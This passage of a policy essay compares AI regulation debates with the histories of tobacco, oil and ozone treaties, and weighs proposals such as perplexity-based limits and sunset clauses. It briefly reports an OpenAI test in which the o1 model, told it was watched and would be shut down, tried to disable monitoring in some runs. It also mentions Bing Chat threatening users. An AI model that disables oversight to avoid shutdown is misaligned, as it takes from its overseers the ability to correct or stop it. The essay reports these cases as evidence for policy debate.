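A month before the episode, the AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had made a full argument for the kind of unease Oreskes expresses about the phrase. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* draws on *Merchants of Doubt* to warn that demands for evidence can delay regulation long after it is needed. One of its examples is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill in 2024, writing that there was little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asking for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

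*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, makes the academic case for evidence. It argues that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before making major policy commitments. It also calls for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a would-be poisoner can find instructions through an ordinary search, restricting chatbots will inconvenience many people and prevent little harm. This is a serious argument, and people who believe AI is dangerous can accept it.

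Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they think the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies disclose selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily detect a model insulting an ethnic group, but may miss subtler prejudice in how it describes people. And a system can seem safe until it fails catastrophically, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches.

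Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they say it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

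They list 15 such measures, including registering powerful models with the government, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they counted nine as fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States. They also explain why voluntary disclosure is not enough. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since opponents can use the documents in court. A company that investigates a risk may therefore be worse off than one that never looks, unless the law requires both to look. Meta's researchers described a similar problem when they complained about the company's lawyers.

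The weakest part of the essay is a game in which readers guess who made three statements that the evidence does not yet justify action. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Lofgren and colleagues on SB 1047, and one from the physicist S. Fred Singer on climate change in 1990. The statements are strikingly similar, but that is not evidence that Lofgren doubted her own argument. Casper and colleagues do warn readers not to judge everyone who calls for evidence by quotations taken out of context.

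They have a better case about disclosure. *A Path* has 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not mention, including a vice presidency at Meta and co-founders' stakes in several AI firms. A later note on the article said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not specify those affiliations. Some of the same authors have since listed company posts in print. The omission was a lapse in an article about regulation, but it does not affect the merits of the argument about marginal risk.

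### How California used the tobacco and oil histories

In September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise California on governing AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote *A Path* and co-founded the AI company World Labs. Bommasani became one of the two lead writers of their report. If the call for evidence was merely a delaying tactic, the report should have asked only for more research.

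Nine months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took a position close to that of *Pitfalls*. It counted predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It favoured whistleblower protection, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting harm, but endorsed no particular bill. It also warned that the opportunity to set good rules might not last.

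Bommasani and colleagues draw much of their argument for transparency from the history of tobacco, since cigarette companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1966 federal law required only a mild warning on each packet, after the industry had resisted stronger ones such as a skull and crossbones that South Dakota was considering. They use the history of oil to argue for independent checks. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. They also cite the accuracy of Exxon's private climate forecasts, a finding from a study that Oreskes co-wrote, so their account is not fully independent of hers.

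Bommasani and colleagues are more restrained in applying these histories than the podcast's subtitle is. They explicitly do not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They note that many AI developers have called for transparency and published thresholds at which they would take safety measures, but that it is not yet clear whether the developers will keep to them. They also say that AI could be worse than cigarettes in one way, because smokers can quit but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

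### Who pays for AI research

Selective funding shapes much of the research on social media, and it is an older worry in AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up computer science professors at four leading universities (Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley). Among the 149 whose funding they could establish, 52% had received grants or awards from large technology companies. The share with any financial tie, including a past job or support as a graduate student, was 84%. Among those who had published on AI ethics, 58% had received grants or awards and 97% had some financial tie.

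The percentages leave out 118 of the 267 professors, who had too little information online to classify. The 77 known to have received company money are 29% of all 267, and the share would be 73% if every unclassified professor had received some too, so the true figure is between 29% and 73%. A graduate internship years ago is a weak reason to distrust a professor's work, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they are not questioning anyone's integrity.

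They also openly acknowledge the limits of the tobacco comparison. They cannot show that technology companies fund universities to influence them, because they have no internal documents like those from the tobacco industry. They admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after colleagues insisted that peer review was enough protection. Readers therefore have reason to judge the evidence separately from that reaction.

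Newer studies count papers instead of careers and get much lower figures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10% of papers at the top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Their share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and public bodies and non-profits were the main funders. Companies also do a great deal of research themselves. In natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, Bosten and Kleinberg's *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that about 28% of papers over the whole period had an author who worked in industry. In 2024, more than one in three did.

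Bosten and Kleinberg count each of these papers as a conflict of interest. But a Google employee's affiliation appears on the first page, so it is less troubling than the undisclosed ties in social media research. Readers still cannot see what the employer kept out. According to leaked documents that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before writing on certain topics, including the effects of AI. This is the closest evidence about AI research to Meta's documents, although pressure on a paper's tone is less serious than stopping a study.

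### Lobbying and manufactured doubt

Much of what AI companies and their investors do against regulation is ordinary lobbying. Venture capitalists and technology executives fought SB 1047 because they thought its reporting requirements were too strict, as Confino notes. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued publicly that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. His firm has an obvious interest in the outcome, but readers know who is speaking and can judge the argument. Spending a lot of money on such a campaign may give companies too much power over legislators, but it doesn't by itself make the campaign manufactured doubt.

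Concealing who paid for an argument comes closer to weaponizing uncertainty. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Schmidt once cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Some opponents of SB 1047 said there was too little evidence of danger, while the industry objected to reporting requirements that might have provided some. This is also troubling, though it involved no concealment. A person can sincerely hold both views, for instance if they think the requirements were badly designed. But a company can't reasonably cite the lack of evidence if it keeps rejecting every proposal to collect it.

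### Companies that warn about their own products

The biggest difference from tobacco is that leading AI companies announce the danger themselves. Altman has described the worst outcome of artificial general intelligence as "lights out for all of us". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it, put the chance of things going badly at 10% to 20%. Cigarette executives never gave such warnings about their products. In 1954, the year after the Plaza Hotel meeting, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other consideration.

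Some AI companies also publish results that make their products look bad, while tobacco companies kept such findings to themselves. OpenAI's safety documentation for its o1 model described a test in which the model was given signs that it was being watched and would be shut down. In 5% of cases, it tried to switch off the monitoring.

Critics think the warnings serve the companies anyway. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accuses them of warning of danger while blocking the rules that would reduce it. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, argues that alarm helps them write the rules themselves. Schmidt's 2023 interview gives that argument some support, because he voiced concern about a race to the bottom and also claimed that only people in the industry could set the limits. A government may feel more need for the companies' advice when a danger sounds frightening and technical.

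Neither charge proves that the fear is insincere. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and the employees who signed the 2024 letter were criticising their own industry. Public warnings also invite legislators to act, so it would be odd for a company to issue them if it only wanted to avoid regulation. Public Citizen's charge is easier to test than Stoller's, because anyone can compare what a company says about danger with the bills it opposes. OpenAI, for example, expressed general support for regulation in June 2024, but this committed it to very little until a specific bill came up.

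Companies can also warn about AI's risks in general while disclosing little about their own products. In 2024, a transparency index that Bommasani and colleagues cite gave major AI developers an average score of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. A company takes on less legal risk by talking about extinction than by admitting that a product it released last year injured a customer.

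Lawsuits over chatbots concern injuries of that kind. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for her daughter's suicide, and Florida's attorney general sued the company earlier that month in connection with two shootings, according to Fortune (2026). A group of state attorneys general was also investigating possible harm to users. OpenAI said that it took their concerns seriously and already had protections in place. The claims in the suits are unproven, and it will be hard to separate a chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life. The suits may give lawyers access to OpenAI's internal documents, which would let them compare what the company knew about these dangers with what it told its users.

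## The Montreal Protocol as a model for AI law

Internal documents can show a court what a company knew, but legislatures often have to write rules before anyone outside the company has seen such documents. Oreskes proposes adaptive management, modeled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. She told Your Undivided Attention that governments should begin with "the least regulation that we think will get the job done". They would then review the evidence on dates fixed in advance and tighten or loosen the rules. She wants the dates written into the law because a vague promise to review the rules later is easy to forget.

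For AI, she suggests a safety commission that would close after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Its members would include technologists, policy experts, labour historians who have studied automation, psychologists who study children, and people who could speak for those at risk. The commission is also her practical answer to Schmidt's claim that only the industry can understand AI. But she doesn't say what powers it would have, and a body that could only give advice could not tighten any rules.

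### How the ozone treaty changes its own limits

Article 6 of the treaty, printed in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, requires member countries to assess their controls "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter". Before each assessment, expert panels report to them on the science, environmental effects, technology and economics.

Article 2(9) then lets the countries adjust the limits. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice, according to the clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the countries that ratify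 it, and ratification can take years. Countries can use the faster procedure to change the amounts and dates for chemicals already on the treaty's list, but adding a new chemical still requires an amendment.

An adjustment can change as little as one number. In 1995 the members tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which industry was using as temporary substitutes for CFCs. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "three point one" with "two point eight" in the formula for the cap. The figure is a percentage of a country's 1989 CFC consumption, so the edit cut that part of its allowance by about a tenth.

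The changes to the CFC schedule were much larger. The table gives the cuts for developed countries, measured against 1986.

| Meeting | Interim cuts | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

According to the UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, the London and Copenhagen meetings both used the Article 2(9) procedure. In five years, a plan to halve CFCs by 1998 became a plan to eliminate them by 1996. Developing countries had about ten more years, and a fund set up at the London meeting helped pay their costs.

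The history supports Oreskes on acting before the science is complete. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole only over the following months. But the treaty's first limit, a 50% cut, was too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the upper atmosphere. The treaty worked because its members noticed this and corrected it quickly. A government that starts with the least regulation likely to work is relying on its ability to notice and correct a weak rule just as quickly.

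Oreskes also says the rules could have become less strict. The members have overwhelmingly used adjustments to tighten them and dealt with hard cases mainly through exemptions, such as one for asthma inhalers.

### Why the climate convention did worse

Oreskes says the 1992 UN climate convention copied the ozone case, and she blames its failure mainly on the fossil-fuel industry. Both efforts began with a general convention and left binding limits to a later protocol, but the climate convention's Kyoto Protocol of 1997 lacked the feature of the ozone treaty that Oreskes most admires, a quick way to adjust its targets. Countries agreed on a second round of emission targets in Doha in December 2012, but enough of them had to ratify the targets before they could take effect. They took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

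The economics of CFCs and fossil fuels were also very different. A few chemical companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, earned only a small share of its revenue from them. These companies could also hope to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, many governments owned the producers, and replacing the fuels would have cost far more than replacing CFCs.

CFC makers resisted regulation as well. Their trade alliance lobbied against controls in the early 1980s and accepted the idea of an international limit only in 1986. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988. Industry resistance alone therefore cannot explain why one treaty succeeded and the other did not. The difference is that the CFC industry gave up fairly soon, which cheap substitutes explain better than a change of heart does.

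Oreskes could fairly reply that resistance affects costs. Good substitutes for many uses of CFCs were not ready in 1987, and the prospect of limits gave companies a reason to develop them. Oil companies may have delayed cheap alternatives to oil by delaying limits on carbon. If so, her explanation would be part of the economic one rather than a competing explanation.

The most capable AI models, like CFCs, come from a handful of companies. But someone who buys a refrigerator wants cold food and doesn't care which gas is inside, whereas someone who pays for a better AI model wants the very capability that a limit would restrict. A substitute, like a new refrigerant, is therefore unlikely to end that conflict.

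### Tonnes of CFCs, and perplexity

The ozone treaty also covered something measurable. A country's figure for each chemical is the tonnes it produces plus imports minus exports, multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential. That potential is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. Halon 1301, once common in fire-fighting systems, has a value of 10, so one tonne counts as ten. Most of the data comes from factory and customs records.

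AI has no agreed quantity of this kind, but OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI's published figures are below 1 because they are logarithms of perplexity, known as the loss. They fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

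Eight days later Altman and Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. This is a form of adaptive management, although the ozone treaty's limits tightened over time and these would loosen.

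The proposal leaves out most of what makes the ozone treaty work. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a proposal meant to start a negotiation, but it will be fair if nobody ever sets numerical limits.

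Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but said that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of the reply, lists the drawbacks.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but it scores 137 against o3's 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As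 Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, used OpenAI's figures to show that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies can shift their measured loss by changing how they train or test a model. Comparing companies is hard even if they are all honest. Models divide text into pieces of different sizes, and longer pieces are harder to guess, so two equally good models can get different scores. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not their levels. The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger.

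Unlike ozone-depleting potential, which estimates damage, perplexity has no known relation to harm. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime campaigner on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. A regulator could therefore set a limit of 0.75 with little idea of what it would prevent.

Other measures have their own problems. Some researchers would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that this requires a definition of which work counts that still holds when companies relabel their projects to escape it. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told followers that perplexity is a better guide than computing power, because much recent progress comes from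 using the same power more efficiently. Testing abilities directly is also difficult, as METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Anthropic prefers to track several measures at once. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Several measures are harder to game than one, but it is also harder to base a limit on them.

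A dispute over measurement could delay regulation as effectively as manufactured doubt. Kaplan's reply doesn't look like an attempt to delay it, since he published data that competitors could use and did not ask anyone to wait for more research. But both companies have an interest in which measure is chosen, because any limit most restricts the company that is ahead on the quantity being measured.

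### Slow rules and old rules

One host doubted that governments could regulate AI this way. He recalled Senator Ted Stevens describing the internet as "a series of tubes" and said that he and his co-host could not keep up with AI news even though doing so was their full-time job. He added that critics on both the left and the right find regulation too slow.

Oreskes replied that the opposition comes mostly from business, but that doesn't answer this objection, because a rule can be slow or outdated no matter who points it out. She added that industries predict ruin, then adapt and usually pass the cost to consumers, but her example was the seat-belt claim, which the Center could not verify.

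She gave a better answer later, when she said conservatives are right that government needs ways to revisit old rules. By the 1970s, she said, American trucking rules from the 1920s and 1930s made no sense, and in the 1990s telecommunications law written for radio needed updating for the internet. She thinks the Clinton administration then moved too fast and did serious damage. Fixed review dates would help with both problems, since governments would have to look at old rules and would have time to do it properly.

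An AI law would need frequent reviews. If a four-year cycle had begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, the first review would have been due in November 2026, after all of OpenAI's published improvements. Four years is only the maximum time between reviews under the Montreal Protocol, though, and its members changed the treaty five times between 1990 and 1999.

### Bodies that expire

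The ten-year commission would depend on a sunset clause, which ends a law or body on a set date unless it is renewed. The Center for Humane Technology corrected Oreskes on sunset clauses, stating that several US statutes have had them but that "no federal agency has been" created with one.

The correction appears to be wrong. In 1989 Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation to sell the assets of failed savings institutions, and the law required it to close by the end of 1996. Congress later moved the deadline up to the end of 1995, when the corporation closed. The Center could argue that it was a government corporation and not strictly an agency, but the law treated it as an agency for some purposes.

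It is still an imperfect precedent, because it had a specific task to finish and nobody expected Congress to renew it. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, is closer to what Oreskes wants. Congress has to renew its authority periodically, and when it didn't in 2015, the bank could not make new loans for about five months. An AI commission would face the same risk. Companies that disliked it could end it by keeping Congress from voting in the tenth year, without having to win an argument for abolishing it. Montreal's members also review their limits on fixed dates, but the existing limits stay in force if they cannot agree on new ones.

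### Review clauses in the EU and California

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is closer to the Montreal design. It requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses of AI, and to review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. It also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. Like a Montreal adjustment, the change would bind everyone without a new law. Banning another use of AI would still require ordinary legislation.

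California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including which models and developers it covers. These reviews will be more frequent than Montreal's, but the legislature must act for any change to take effect.
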